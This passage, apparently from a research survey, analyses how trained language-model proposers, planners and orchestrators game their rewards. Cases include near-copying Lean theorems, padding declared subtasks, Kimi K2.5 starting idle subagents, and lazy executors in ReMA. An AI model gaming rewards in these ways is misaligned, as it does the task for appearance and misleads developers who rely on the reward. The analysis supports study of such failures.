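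The proposer also gamed this reward in a second experiment, where it wrote theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its prompt contained a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof of that theorem served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference direction was to write the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt, many with only the names changed. When the reward was one minus the solve rate, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

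The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor that falls to zero as the wording of the two theorems becomes identical. Copying then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 on, and the solver reached the older reward's final coverage with 40% fewer GPU-hours. With novelty as the only reward, it solved on average 7.9 fewer theorems than with the older reward, while with the combined reward it solved 13.6 more. These differences in theorems solved are small for single runs on a set of 3,323, but the jump in copying is far too large to be noise.

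### Paying for declared subtasks

In the systems described so far, the proposer writes a whole task at once. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has it write subtasks too, which makes it more like a planner. The proposer acts in the environment, announces a candidate task, and then carries it out. Along the way it can declare a subtask it has just completed, and the system saves a snapshot of the environment. When the proposer finishes, it submits a final task description and the system saves the final state. The solver sees only this description. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the final state, and otherwise the fraction of saved subtask states it reached.

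For a valid proposal, the proposer earns

R = (1 − |2s − 1|) + 0.3K + 0.3A,

where K is the number of declared subtasks and A is the number of different kinds of action it used. The first term is largest, at 1, when the solver succeeds half the time. The other two have no cap in the formula. Leaving out the last term, a task that the solver always solves earns 1.2 if it comes with four declared subtasks, while a perfectly calibrated task with no subtasks earns 1. This is a clear incentive to pad. A filter removes a subtask as redundant only if it has both the same saved state as another and a similar description.

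Liu and colleagues tested for padding in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone-style apps that an agent controls by writing Python code. They used backward program slicing, a software engineering technique that starts from the line producing a result and repeatedly traces back to the lines that supplied the values used. Lines outside this slice had no influence on the result. In one of their examples, the proposer logs in to a music app, looks through the user's liked songs and playlists, creates a playlist and adds four songs. Adding a song requires a playlist, a song and a login, so the slice includes the steps that supplied them, but it would exclude a calendar check made along the way.

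Liu and colleagues compared this proposer with one trained without the subtask reward, a comparison needed to isolate the reward's effect. The two produced trajectories of similar length, but the one trained with the reward made fewer app calls on average, and a larger share of its steps and calls fell inside the slice. Over training, the number of links where one subtask's result feeds a later step rose from 0.57 to 1.13 per proposal, while the number of different app functions per task fell from 5.9 to 5.2. Padding would be expected to produce longer trajectories with more unused steps, so they conclude that the reward encouraged relevant subtasks.

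Adding subtasks raised the solver's success rate on AppWorld from 45.8% to 59.7%, with the largest gains on the most complex tasks. Liu and colleagues note that this comparison changes both the tasks and the solver's reward, so it does not show which change helped.

The slicing test is good evidence against irrelevant steps but weaker evidence against trivial subtasks. In the music example, the proposer declared logging in as a subtask, against the instructions in its prompt, and the filter accepted it. Slicing cannot catch this because every later step depends on the login. A proposer could collect 0.3 for each unavoidable step without adding any irrelevant ones.

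The subtask counts are also hard to reconcile. The average number of declared subtasks rises to 2.3 in one analysis and to 1.19 in another. The second analysis also gives an average of 1.22 subtasks per proposal that rest on real interaction with the apps. These should be a subset of the declared subtasks, so their average should not exceed 1.19. If 2.3 is the right total, nearly half of the declared subtasks would not rest on real interaction.

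### Where the comparison with a planner breaks down

Proposers and planners both write objectives for another policy and earn reward based on what that policy does. Both also produce similar degenerate objectives. The one-line bugs are trivial, the renamed theorems are redundant, and the ambiguous Python programs have meaningless checks. The remedies also carry over to some extent. For example, a gate that rejects malformed tasks before training could also reject malformed subgoals.

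A proposer differs from a planner mainly in having no outside task to serve. When a planner writes "look around the kitchen", the task reward eventually shows whether the mug reached the cabinet, and outcome gating depends on that result. A proposer's task can be too easy, too hard or malformed, but its relevance can be judged only if the developer supplies an outside goal. *CompassPlay* uses 32 mathematics problems for this purpose.

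Planners and proposers also need to set different levels of difficulty. A planner's subgoal should be something the executor can complete, and an easy one like "find a mug" is fine if the task requires a mug. A proposer's tasks need to be harder because the solver learns nothing from easy ones. A planner trained on the bug-insertion reward would tend to set subgoals that the executor fails about three times in four.

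Explorer-Zero lies between the two, since its subtasks are meant to contribute to a final task. But the proposer writes the description of that task after it has acted, so it can make almost any step relevant by mentioning it there. Staying relevant is therefore easier for this proposer than for a planner, which cannot change the task it was given. For example, a planner told to "put a heated mug in the cabinet" cannot add a fork to the task after washing one.

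## Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator that starts subagents with nothing to do

If the reward counts subgoals, a planner can raise it by creating more of them, even though it cannot rewrite its task. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained to divide work among many subagents. The report names two opposite failures. In serial collapse, the orchestrator does everything itself. In spurious parallelism, which Moonshot calls reward hacking, it starts many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task.

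### The orchestrator and its subagents

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. In a mode called Agent Swarm, it acts as an orchestrator with two extra tools. One creates a subagent with a name and standing instructions, and the other sends a subagent a task in plain language. Several subagents can run at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

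In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, a user supplied 24 hours of gameplay video, split into 32 files, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator created 32 subagents and gave each one file to analyse. It later created nine more to cut clips. The division is meaningful because each subagent has a different job and the page needs all of their results.

Moonshot's training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator receives their messages as observations, much like search results. Moonshot froze them because some subagents can fail even when the final answer is correct, or do well when it is wrong, so training everything together would make it hard to tell which part deserved the reward. To save compute, Moonshot began with small subagents and later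 switched to larger ones.

A frozen subagent cannot learn to declare its work finished early, so any gaming has to come from how many subagents the orchestrator starts and what it asks them to do.

### Why an orchestrator stops delegating

Moonshot describes serial collapse as a local optimum and points to delayed, sparse and unstable feedback. The collapse could also result from how the training algorithm, PARL, evaluates attempts. Like GRPO, PARL compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. An untrained orchestrator probably delegates badly, so its attempts with subagents score below those in which it works alone, and training makes delegation rarer. Once no attempt in the group delegates, the comparison can no longer favor delegation.

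*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports a similar collapse in an orchestrator that calls agents and tools in a fixed format. When reinforcement learning started from a base model, most attempts ended in formatting or execution errors, rewards were rare, and the model drifted towards answering directly without tools. The remedy was to fine-tune the model on example attempts, including some that recovered from errors, so that it could make valid calls before reinforcement learning began. Moonshot instead addressed the collapse in Kimi K2.5 by rewarding delegation.

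### Three rewards

For a task x and a solution y, the orchestrator's reward is

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The task reward r_perf measures the success and quality of the solution. The orchestrator receives the instantiation reward r_parallel for starting subagents. The finish reward r_finish depends on the share of subagents that complete their subtasks. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the instantiation and finish rewards.

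The instantiation reward counters serial collapse because an attempt that uses subagents now earns some reward even when its answer is no better. It also creates the incentive for spurious parallelism. An orchestrator facing a question that one search would answer could start twenty subagents, tell each to "gather background on the topic", and collect the reward. Those subtasks would be redundant, and most would be irrelevant to the answer. Moonshot gives no example of spurious parallelism.

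Moonshot's K2.5 report states that the instantiation reward works by encouraging the orchestrator to start subagents, and Kimi's launch announcement uses the same wording. Later accounts describe the reward differently. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the next version, lists it as "True parallelism achieved" and describes serial collapse as handing everything to one subagent. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes the instantiation reward as a reward for genuine speedup over working serially.

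The original wording also fits the rest of the reward better. If the term rewarded only actual speedup, starting idle subagents would not increase it, and Moonshot would have had little reason to add another term against them. The help page may describe a later version of the reward or summarize it loosely.

### What the finish reward leaves open

The finish reward penalises the orchestrator for some cases of starting subagents with nothing to do. A subagent with a vague or impossible assignment is likely to run out of steps, which lowers the finish rate. Moonshot argues that the reward therefore enforces feasibility and guides the orchestrator towards valid and effective ways of dividing the task.

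The claim about feasibility is sound, but the claim about effectiveness is weaker. Trivial subtasks finish most reliably, so the finish reward on its own would favor easy subtasks. This is an inference from the form of the reward, and Moonshot does not report that it happened. Much depends on the subgoal check, which Moonshot does not define. Zhang takes it to mean that every subagent terminates. Under that check, a subagent that gives up and returns an apology would count as finished.

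As an invented example of how the reward terms interact, suppose the instantiation reward is the number of subagents divided by 20, capped at 1, and the finish reward is the fraction of subagents that finish. An orchestrator that works alone gets neither reward.

| Approach | Finish rate | Task success | Task reward only | λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0 | λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5 | λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
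| Works alone | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 useful subtasks | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 20 vague subtasks | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| 20 trivial subtasks | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.65 |

With the instantiation reward alone, starting any twenty subagents scores higher than starting five useful ones. Adding the finish reward at the same weight lowers the vague subtasks' score below that of the useful ones, but the trivial subtasks then score highest. When the two weights are equal, trivial subtasks score highest at any weight above about 0.26.

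As in the mug example, weaker executors lower the threshold. It would fall to about 0.11 if the subagents finished only 40% of the useful subtasks and task success dropped to 0.60. Moonshot used its small subagents first, and the word "annealed" implies that it also set the weights highest at the start. If so, the reward would have favored trivial subtasks most strongly early in training.

### Annealing the weights to zero

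Moonshot's last safeguard is to gradually anneal λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only the task reward. In the invented example, the five useful subtasks then score highest, and both kinds of empty swarm score lower than working alone.

If the weights fall before the orchestrator has learned to divide tasks well, working alone may again score higher and serial collapse can return. If they fall too late, the orchestrator may by then be starting useless subagents on nearly every attempt. Training would then have few attempts without them for comparison, so the behavior would fade slowly.

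Annealing also cannot remove waste that doesn't make the answer worse. An orchestrator that starts five useful subagents and fifteen idle ones may succeed as often as one that starts only the five useful ones, in which case both earn the same task reward.

Zhang suspects that denser rewards give a policy more to exploit, and found no theory of how to schedule such weights. The survey suggests tying the schedule to a measurable sign that training has converged instead of to the number of training steps. Zhang also points out that a successful attempt with subagents does not show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Sampling several attempts at the same problem gives a rough answer, but only as long as some of them delegate and others do not.

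### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also chose tasks and a step limit that make delegation useful in itself. Its synthetic prompts call for searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning and combining them later, analysing long documents, or downloading large numbers of files. A single agent has trouble finishing these tasks within its limits. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

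The limit applies to critical steps, which approximate how long a task takes when some of the work overlaps. Moonshot divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾)

Here S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number taken by subagent i. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts.

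Suppose a task is to profile twelve companies, and each profile takes five steps. The orchestrator needs one step to start a group of subagents and one to write the final answer.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 60 + 1 = 61 | 61 |
| 4 subagents, 3 companies each | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 | 62 |
| 4 subagents, one with 9 companies and three with 1 | 1 + 45 + 1 = 47 | 62 |
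| 12 subagents, 1 company each | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 | 62 |
| 4 subagents, 3 companies each, plus 20 idle ones taking 2 steps each | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 | 102 |

Dividing the work evenly helps far more than dividing it unevenly among the same number of subagents. Moonshot argues that creating excess subtasks brings little benefit under this measure. That is true of the last arrangement, but the excess subtasks bring no penalty either. The twenty idle subagents add forty steps of wasted work but no critical steps, because each finishes before the slowest useful one.

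Penalizing total work would discourage this behavior. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains an orchestrator over frozen executors, but its objective includes a penalty for execution. It rewards task performance and plan completeness, meaning whether the plan is well formed and executable. The forty wasted steps would therefore lower the reward. However, a heavy penalty could favor working alone and bring back serial collapse.

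### Moonshot's results and what it left out

Moonshot used three benchmarks to compare K2.5 working alone with K2.5 running a swarm. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, WideSearch requires compiling large tables of facts, and the third is Moonshot's own collection of large search, download, reading and writing tasks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
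|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp overstates the value of delegation. The single agent in that comparison failed any question that outgrew its context window, the amount of text it can hold at once. When Moonshot let it discard old history, it reached 74.9%, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points. Moonshot designed the tasks in its in-house benchmark to reward working in parallel. The comparisons also do not equalise the amount of work. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps in addition to the orchestrator's 15.

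On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. In the technical report, this is a reduction in execution time, while in the launch announcement it is a reduction in critical steps, which in turn shortens execution time.

Moonshot also shows that accuracy and the average level of parallelism rose together during training. The rise in accuracy is moderate evidence that spurious parallelism did not dominate, since handing out empty work should not help an orchestrator answer more questions correctly. The rise in parallelism is much weaker evidence, because useless subagents raise it too. A continued rise after the weights reached zero would be the most informative sign, because starting subagents no longer earned reward by itself at that point. Moonshot does not disclose when the weights reached zero.

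Moonshot also does not give formulas for the instantiation and finish rewards, their starting weights or the annealing schedule. It reports no ablation, a training run that leaves out one component to measure its effect. A run without the finish reward would show how much spurious parallelism that term prevents, and a run without annealing would show how much remains. Moonshot does not state how often the hack appeared or how many subagents it involved. The diagnosis is plausible because the reward clearly creates the incentive, but the evidence that the remedies worked is indirect. Zhang likewise concludes that the published description is not detailed enough to reproduce the training.

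Moonshot has nevertheless kept the method. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the help page for the K3 version, describes PARL as the training method for swarms of up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5.

### More parallel work without a matching gain in time

K2.5's weights are public, so outsiders can test the trained orchestrator even though they cannot inspect its training. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.5 and nine other models as orchestrators on 400 problems across eight kinds of task. Each orchestrator chose its subagents from the same six smaller models and had to delegate, because it could not use tools or answer by itself. This rules out serial collapse in Moonshot's original sense, although an orchestrator could still hand everything to one subagent.

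Gao and colleagues measured two things about parallel work. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, over the time when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is

(T_model + T_tool) / T_wall

where T_model and T_tool are the total time spent on all model and tool calls, and T_wall is the time the task actually took. A gain of 1 means that the calls ran one after another.

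K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the ten models, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain but only a moderate parallelism rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend on how well the orchestrator structures the work, including whether it avoids needless waiting and repetition.

This might be a leftover habit of starting too many subagents, but the evidence for that is weak. Qwen3.5-397B also had a far higher rate than most of the models, and Gao and colleagues attribute the high rates of both models to how readily they take up parallel work from the prompt. The formulas suggest another explanation. If every subagent is busy throughout and the orchestrator spends little time working alone, the gain should roughly equal the rate. A gain well below the rate therefore suggests that subagents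 sit waiting or that the orchestrator takes a long time between groups.

Neither measure distinguishes redundant work, a kind of spurious parallelism, from useful parallel work. If five subagents run the same ten-minute search at the same time, the rate is 5 and the gain is 50/10 = 5, although one subagent would have finished just as quickly.

K2.5's accuracy was also low, averaging 32.8 across the eight tasks, ninth of the ten models, against 50.5 for GPT-5.4. On batch downloading, a kind of task Moonshot lists among its training prompts, it scored 36.5 against GPT-5.4's 87.8. It did much better at finding the causes of software failures and at a treasure-hunt game, where it came second. Moonshot trained K2.5 to direct subagents based on its own models, with its own tools, so some of the shortfall may come from working with unfamiliar subagents. On the WideSearch tasks it scored 12.1, below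 the 79.0 that Moonshot reports for its own system.

Gao and colleagues also ran a control that Moonshot's comparisons lack. They gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the same budget as a swarm directed by that model and let it revise its work until it had spent the budget. On long-text generation, the extra budget raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, while the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also did better at understanding many documents and at wide search, but not at finding the causes of software failures. Delegation can therefore help more than extra computation alone, at least on some tasks.

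The benchmark's closest measure of spurious parallelism is a language-model judge that reads the orchestrator's actions and scores how well it divided the task. The judge is instructed to penalise subproblems that do not belong to the task and the same subproblem repeated under different labels. On a sample of 400 attempts, its scores for dividing the task had a correlation of 0.79 with a human's. Unlike a finish rate, these scores take the content of subtasks into account, but Gao and colleagues used the judge only for evaluation. If its scores were used as a training reward, the orchestrator could learn to game them too.

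## EAGLET: plans that earn reward because the executor is strong

A planner can earn the task reward for a useless plan when the executor can finish the task alone. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLET, a training method designed to address this problem. Its planner, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, reads the task instruction and writes one plan for the whole task. An executor receives the instruction and the plan, then acts without further help.

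In one ALFWorld example from the EAGLET paper, the task is to put a hot cup in the cabinet. Without a plan, GPT-4.1 heated a mug instead of a cup, put it in a cabinet and kept declaring the task complete until it reached the 30-step limit. EAGLET's plan was to find a suitable cup, heat it in the microwave and place it in a cabinet. With that plan, GPT-4.1 finished in 16 steps.

### Credit without contribution

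The simplest reward for such a planner is the executor's completion rate when it follows the plan. Si and colleagues object that a capable executor can complete the task through its own planning, so a poor plan can still get a high reward. This is a problem of credit assignment, or working out which decision produced the result, rather than cheating by the planner.

The harm from rewarding poor plans depends on the training algorithm. EAGLET uses GRPO and compares each plan's reward with the average for a group of eight plans for the same task. If the executor succeeds with all eight, they earn the same reward, so the group neither reinforces the poor plans nor teaches the planner to write better ones. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the planner's plans can drift.

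An executor that nearly always succeeds also adds noise. If it completes a task 90% of the time under any plan, a group of eight attempts contains at least one failure 57% of the time. Training then discourages a plan that failed only by chance.

### The executor capability gain reward

EAGLET rewards a plan for how much it improves the executors' performance. Two frozen executors, a novice and an expert, each attempt the task once with the plan and once without. The novice is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the expert is the same model after reinforcement learning on the tasks with GiGPO, so they differ mainly in skill.

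For a plan p and an executor π, the reward is

R(p, π) = 1 if r_with > r_without, and 0 otherwise

R̂(p, π) = R(p, π) × (1 + α)^(n − m)

Here r_with and r_without are the completion scores, between 0 and 1, of the runs with and without the plan. The run with the plan takes m steps and the run without it takes n. Si and colleagues set α to 0.2. The planner's full reward is

R_final = R̂(p, expert) + R̂(p, novice) + R_format

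The format reward R_format is 1 if the planner puts its thinking and its plan inside the required tags, and 0 otherwise. Once all eight plans in a group have the right tags, this term is the same for each and no longer affects the comparison.

On ALFWorld, where only a completed task counts, a plan earns the gain reward only if the executor succeeds with it and fails without it. A failed run will usually last until the 30-step limit. If the executor then finishes in 20 steps with the plan, the plan earns 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and if it finishes in 12 steps, the plan earns about 26.6. The bonus for shorter runs can therefore outweigh every other part of the reward. But it applies only when the completion score improves, so a plan earns no bonus for halving the time on a task the executor already solves.

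Before this stage, the planner learned to imitate plans that a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, wrote from records of successful attempts. Si and colleagues discarded any plan that made either executor do worse, but kept plans that made no difference.

### Results with and without the plan

Si and colleagues tested EAGLET on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives the average reward out of 100, without and then with EAGLET's plans. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld columns cover only task variants and rooms that did not appear in training, and the last column also includes those that did.

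| Executor | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (novice) | 42.2 → 61.6 | 28.4 → 55.2 | 56.3 → 66.7 | 39.5 → 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GiGPO (expert) | 74.5 → 83.6 | 88.6 → 91.8 | 82.5 → 86.2 | 82.8 → 87.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.9 → 85.6 | 72.4 → 83.6 | 70.2 → 74.7 | 75.5 → 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.2 → 90.1 | 83.6 → 90.7 | 75.3 → 80.1 | 84.5 → 88.1 |

These direct comparisons with and without the plan are good evidence that the trained planner writes useful plans. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 took no part in its training but still improved with its plans. They also needed fewer steps on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, with GPT-5's average falling from 11.4 to 9.4. The benefit is much smaller for strong executors. GPT-5 gained 3.6 points, compared with 19.9 for the novice.

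It is less clear whether the gain reward caused the improvement. Si and colleagues compared it with plain completion reward in an ablation, but only on ALFWorld. GPT-4.1 was the executor at test time in every row below.

| Planner | ALFWorld score |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.5 |
| Imitation only | 79.6 |
| Imitation, then novice's completion rate as reward | 81.5 |
| Imitation, then gain for the expert only | 80.0 |
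| Imitation, then gain for the novice only | 82.7 |
| Imitation, then gain for both executors | 84.0 |

The planner trained with the completion reward still did better than after imitation alone. However, the completion rate in this test came from the novice, the executor that most needs a plan. Si and colleagues' argument is about strong executors, but they did not train a planner on a strong executor's completion rate.

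The fairest comparison uses the novice for both rewards. In that comparison, the gain reward scores 1.2 points higher, or about three of the 274 test tasks, and part of that lead may come from the bonus for shorter runs. Each score averages four runs, but a difference this small is still weak evidence.

Training on the expert's gain alone improved on imitation by only 0.4 points. Si and colleagues give two reasons: the reward was very sparse, and the expert could complete tasks even with a low-quality plan, which then earned a high reward. The first reason fits the formula for the gain reward. The second applies better to the completion reward, because a plan earns no gain reward if the expert also succeeds without it.

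The method also needs more compute than its training time suggests. Si and colleagues report an eightfold reduction in training compared with GiGPO, based on about 50 iterations instead of about 400. But the expert executor is trained with GiGPO, so a developer who does not already have one must train it first. Each plan also requires up to four executor runs, or up to 32 for a group of eight plans.

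### Luck in a single pair of runs

One run with the plan and one without can differ by chance. The following arithmetic is a check on the method and does not come from its authors. Suppose a plan is useless, so the executor succeeds with probability p either way, and the two runs are independent. The plan earns the gain reward when the first run succeeds and the second fails, which happens with probability

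p(1 − p).

This is 25% at p = 0.5 and 9% at p = 0.9. At p = 1 it is zero, so no plan can earn the gain reward on a task the executor always solves.

Si and colleagues describe a single run for each condition and do not mention averaging over several runs or matching the random choices between conditions. It is therefore reasonable to assume the two runs are independent, though they may not be. Even a deterministic executor may act differently when its prompt contains irrelevant text.

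If the executor succeeds with the plan with probability q, the plan earns the reward with probability q(1 − p). Average ALFWorld scores give a rough idea of how well this reward distinguishes useful plans from useless ones for each executor, but using them treats all tasks as equally difficult. If the executor always solves some tasks and never solves others, a useless plan earns the reward less often than this estimate implies.

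| Executor | Success without plan | Success with EAGLET's plan | Useless plan rewarded | EAGLET's plan rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 26% | 55% | 19% | 41% |
| Expert | 87% | 90% | 11% | 12% |

EAGLET's plans earn reward with the novice executor about twice as often as useless plans do, but with the expert the two earn reward at nearly the same rate. This probably explains why the planner learned so little from the expert's gain alone. A weak executor is more informative here, whereas in the mug example it made an easy subgoal more attractive.

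Within a single task, the factor 1 − p is the same for all eight plans, so on average q(1 − p) ranks them in the same order as the completion rate q. Leaving aside the bonus for shorter runs, the gain reward mainly changes how much each task counts. Tasks that the executor usually solves alone count for little, which removes some of the noise from unlucky failures but gives the planner no new information about how to help on those tasks.

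If all eight plans share one run without a plan, this effect is exact on ALFWorld. Every plan earns zero when that run succeeds and its ordinary completion reward when that run fails. Si and colleagues describe the run without a plan as part of scoring each plan. If that run is repeated for each plan, two equally good plans can earn different rewards because of luck in runs that neither plan influenced. The bonus for shorter runs enlarges these differences, since a lucky success in 15 steps against a failure at 30 earns about 15.4.

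### Averaging over several runs

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, address the noise directly. Their planner writes the reasoning for a programming or mathematics problem, and a frozen executor turns it into a program or an answer. The executor makes K attempts with the reasoning and K without it, and the gain u is the difference between the two success rates. The planner's reward is

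0.5V + 0.5Qu

where V measures whether the executor's result is correct, and Q is a separate model's score, from 0 to 1, for the quality of the reasoning.

Unlike EAGLET's gain, u can be negative. For a useless plan, lucky and unlucky differences cancel, so u averages zero. EAGLET's rule counts the lucky differences and ignores the unlucky ones, so averaging more runs would not fix this bias. With p = 0.5, a useless plan would come out ahead 34% of the time with three runs on each side, compared with 25% with one run on each side, because ties become rarer.

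Han and colleagues tried K = 1, 3 and 5 on programming problems with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average scores were 53.75%, 54.89% and 53.18%, compared with 52.28% for a planner trained only on whether the result was correct. They suggest that one run is too noisy and that five runs smooth out useful differences between plans. Their main results average three training seeds, but they do not mention repeated seeds for this comparison, so the dip at K = 5 may be chance.

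The gain also needed to be combined with the task reward. Trained on Qu alone, the planner scored 52.69%, only 0.41 points higher than with completion reward alone. A plan can earn Qu by making success more likely on a problem the executor still usually fails. With the quality score but no gain, the planner scored 51.55%, lower than with completion reward alone.

The quality score Q also makes the subtraction of the no-plan success rate matter. The executor's success rate without a plan is the same for every plan in a GRPO group, so subtracting it alone makes no difference to the comparison. Q varies from plan to plan, so after multiplying by it, reasoning that looks good earns more if it helps the executor and loses more if it hurts.

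### Lazy executors under a shared reward

The opposite failure occurs when the planner does all the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, where a planner and an executor take turns on a mathematics problem. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives the same credit from one final reward.

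In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The executor gave an empty reply, then repeated 2,520 after the planner declared the problem finished. In other attempts the executor copied or summarised what the planner had written. The shared reward cannot discourage this when the planner is right, because both roles earn full credit.

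A separate survey by Zhang lists lazy agents as a known risk of shared rewards. It found only one work among the 84 it selected that explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed (the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions). A small change means that the step had little influence. Before training, both roles had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the executor's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. This is good evidence that training produced the laziness. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell only from 75.0% to 74.4%, or three problems.

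They trace the laziness to ReMA's training objective, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and earn the same reward, but one takes two turns and the other six. If the turns are otherwise equal, each turn in the short attempt has three times the effect on training. During the first 20 training steps, attempts with an idle executor were shorter, so the successful ones among them received extra reinforcement.

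The explanation works for attempts that score above average. Zhang and colleagues also claim that below-average short attempts are penalized less, but under their formula the larger weight increases the penalty too. The bias therefore favors lazy attempts only if they succeed often enough.

The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by turns and adds a small reward for influence. It measures a step's influence by comparing the probability of the next step with and without that step in the history, then averaging the result over similar steps from other attempts. The printed formula subtracts these probabilities in the order that would favor steps that make the next one less likely, probably a notation error. Another reward trains the executor to discard its earlier answers and start again when they are misleading.

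| Training, seven-billion-parameter model | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Planner and executor, untrained | 50.24% |
| ReMA | 51.97% |
| One model alone, trained with GRPO | 55.08% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.43% |

ReMA improved on the untrained pair but did worse than a single model, so splitting the roles hurt performance in this case. Both of Dr. MAMR's main changes seem to matter. It scored 52.34% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but only 47.85% when Zhang and colleagues restored the division by turns and 45.31% when they removed the influence reward.

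An executor can have a large influence without being useful, for example by writing a wrong number that the planner then uses. Dr. MAMR limits this risk by giving the influence signal a weight of only 0.1 beside the outcome. EAGLET's comparison avoids the problem because it measures whether the task gets done, but it needs extra executor runs, while Dr. MAMR reuses attempts already produced in training.

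Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn with a model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, but the evidence for this is thin because their formula adds the judge's score to the term that tracks how far the policy has moved, instead of to the reward. ReMA's training also collapsed without a judge, after about 150 steps.

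A frozen executor, such as the one in EAGLET or the subagents in Kimi K2.5, cannot learn to be lazy in this way. ReMA cannot freeze one role while training the other because both share the same weights.

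## HiPER and option-critic: subgoals replaced at every step

The planner can stop planning by replacing its subgoal after every action, even without a lazy executor or a faulty check. Reinforcement-learning researchers saw this problem in agents navigating small grid worlds before anyone trained language models as planners.

### Options and the rule for ending them

An option is the older counterpart of a subgoal. It has a policy for choosing actions, a set of states where it can start, and a rule giving the probability that it ends in each state. In a building with several rooms, one option might be to walk to the north door. A separate policy over options acts as the planner, picking the next option whenever one ends.

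Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced option-critic in 2017. Their method learns the options, including the rules for ending them, from the task reward, so a designer does not have to write them by hand. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why the learned ending rule goes wrong. Let Q(s, o) be the expected return from running option o in state s. The update for the ending rule uses the advantage

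A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − maxₒ′ Q(s, o′)

The current option is one of the candidates in the maximum, so the advantage is zero if that option is the best one available and negative otherwise. Training raises the probability of ending the option when the advantage is negative and leaves it unchanged when the advantage is zero, so the probability is never lowered. Suppose that in some state the current option has an estimated value of 0.70 and another has 0.72. Training makes the current option more likely to end there. If the estimates later swap places, the other option becomes more likely to end too, and the first increase remains.

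This happens because ending an option carries no penalty. The policy over options can pick the same option again, so letting an option continue does not increase the return.

The drift is slightly weaker under another definition of the advantage. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compares the current option with the average value under the policy over options. If that policy picks at random a tenth of the time and otherwise picks the best option, the best option's advantage is a tenth of its lead over the average option, which weakly discourages ending it.

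### Remedies and the opposite collapse

In 2018, Harb and colleagues proposed a deliberation cost, a fixed penalty η that the agent receives whenever an option ends. An option then becomes more likely to end only if the alternative is better by more than η. With η = 0.05, an option worth 0.70 would become more likely to end if the alternative were worth 0.80, but not if it were worth 0.72.

If the cost is too high, one option can run for the whole episode, so the planner makes only one decision. Ammoura and colleagues note that the right cost depends on the scale of the values, since a cost of 0.05 matters when options differ in value by 0.02 but is negligible when they differ by 2. A later variant lowers the cost as an option gets longer, but they argue that this can favour long options until one dominates.

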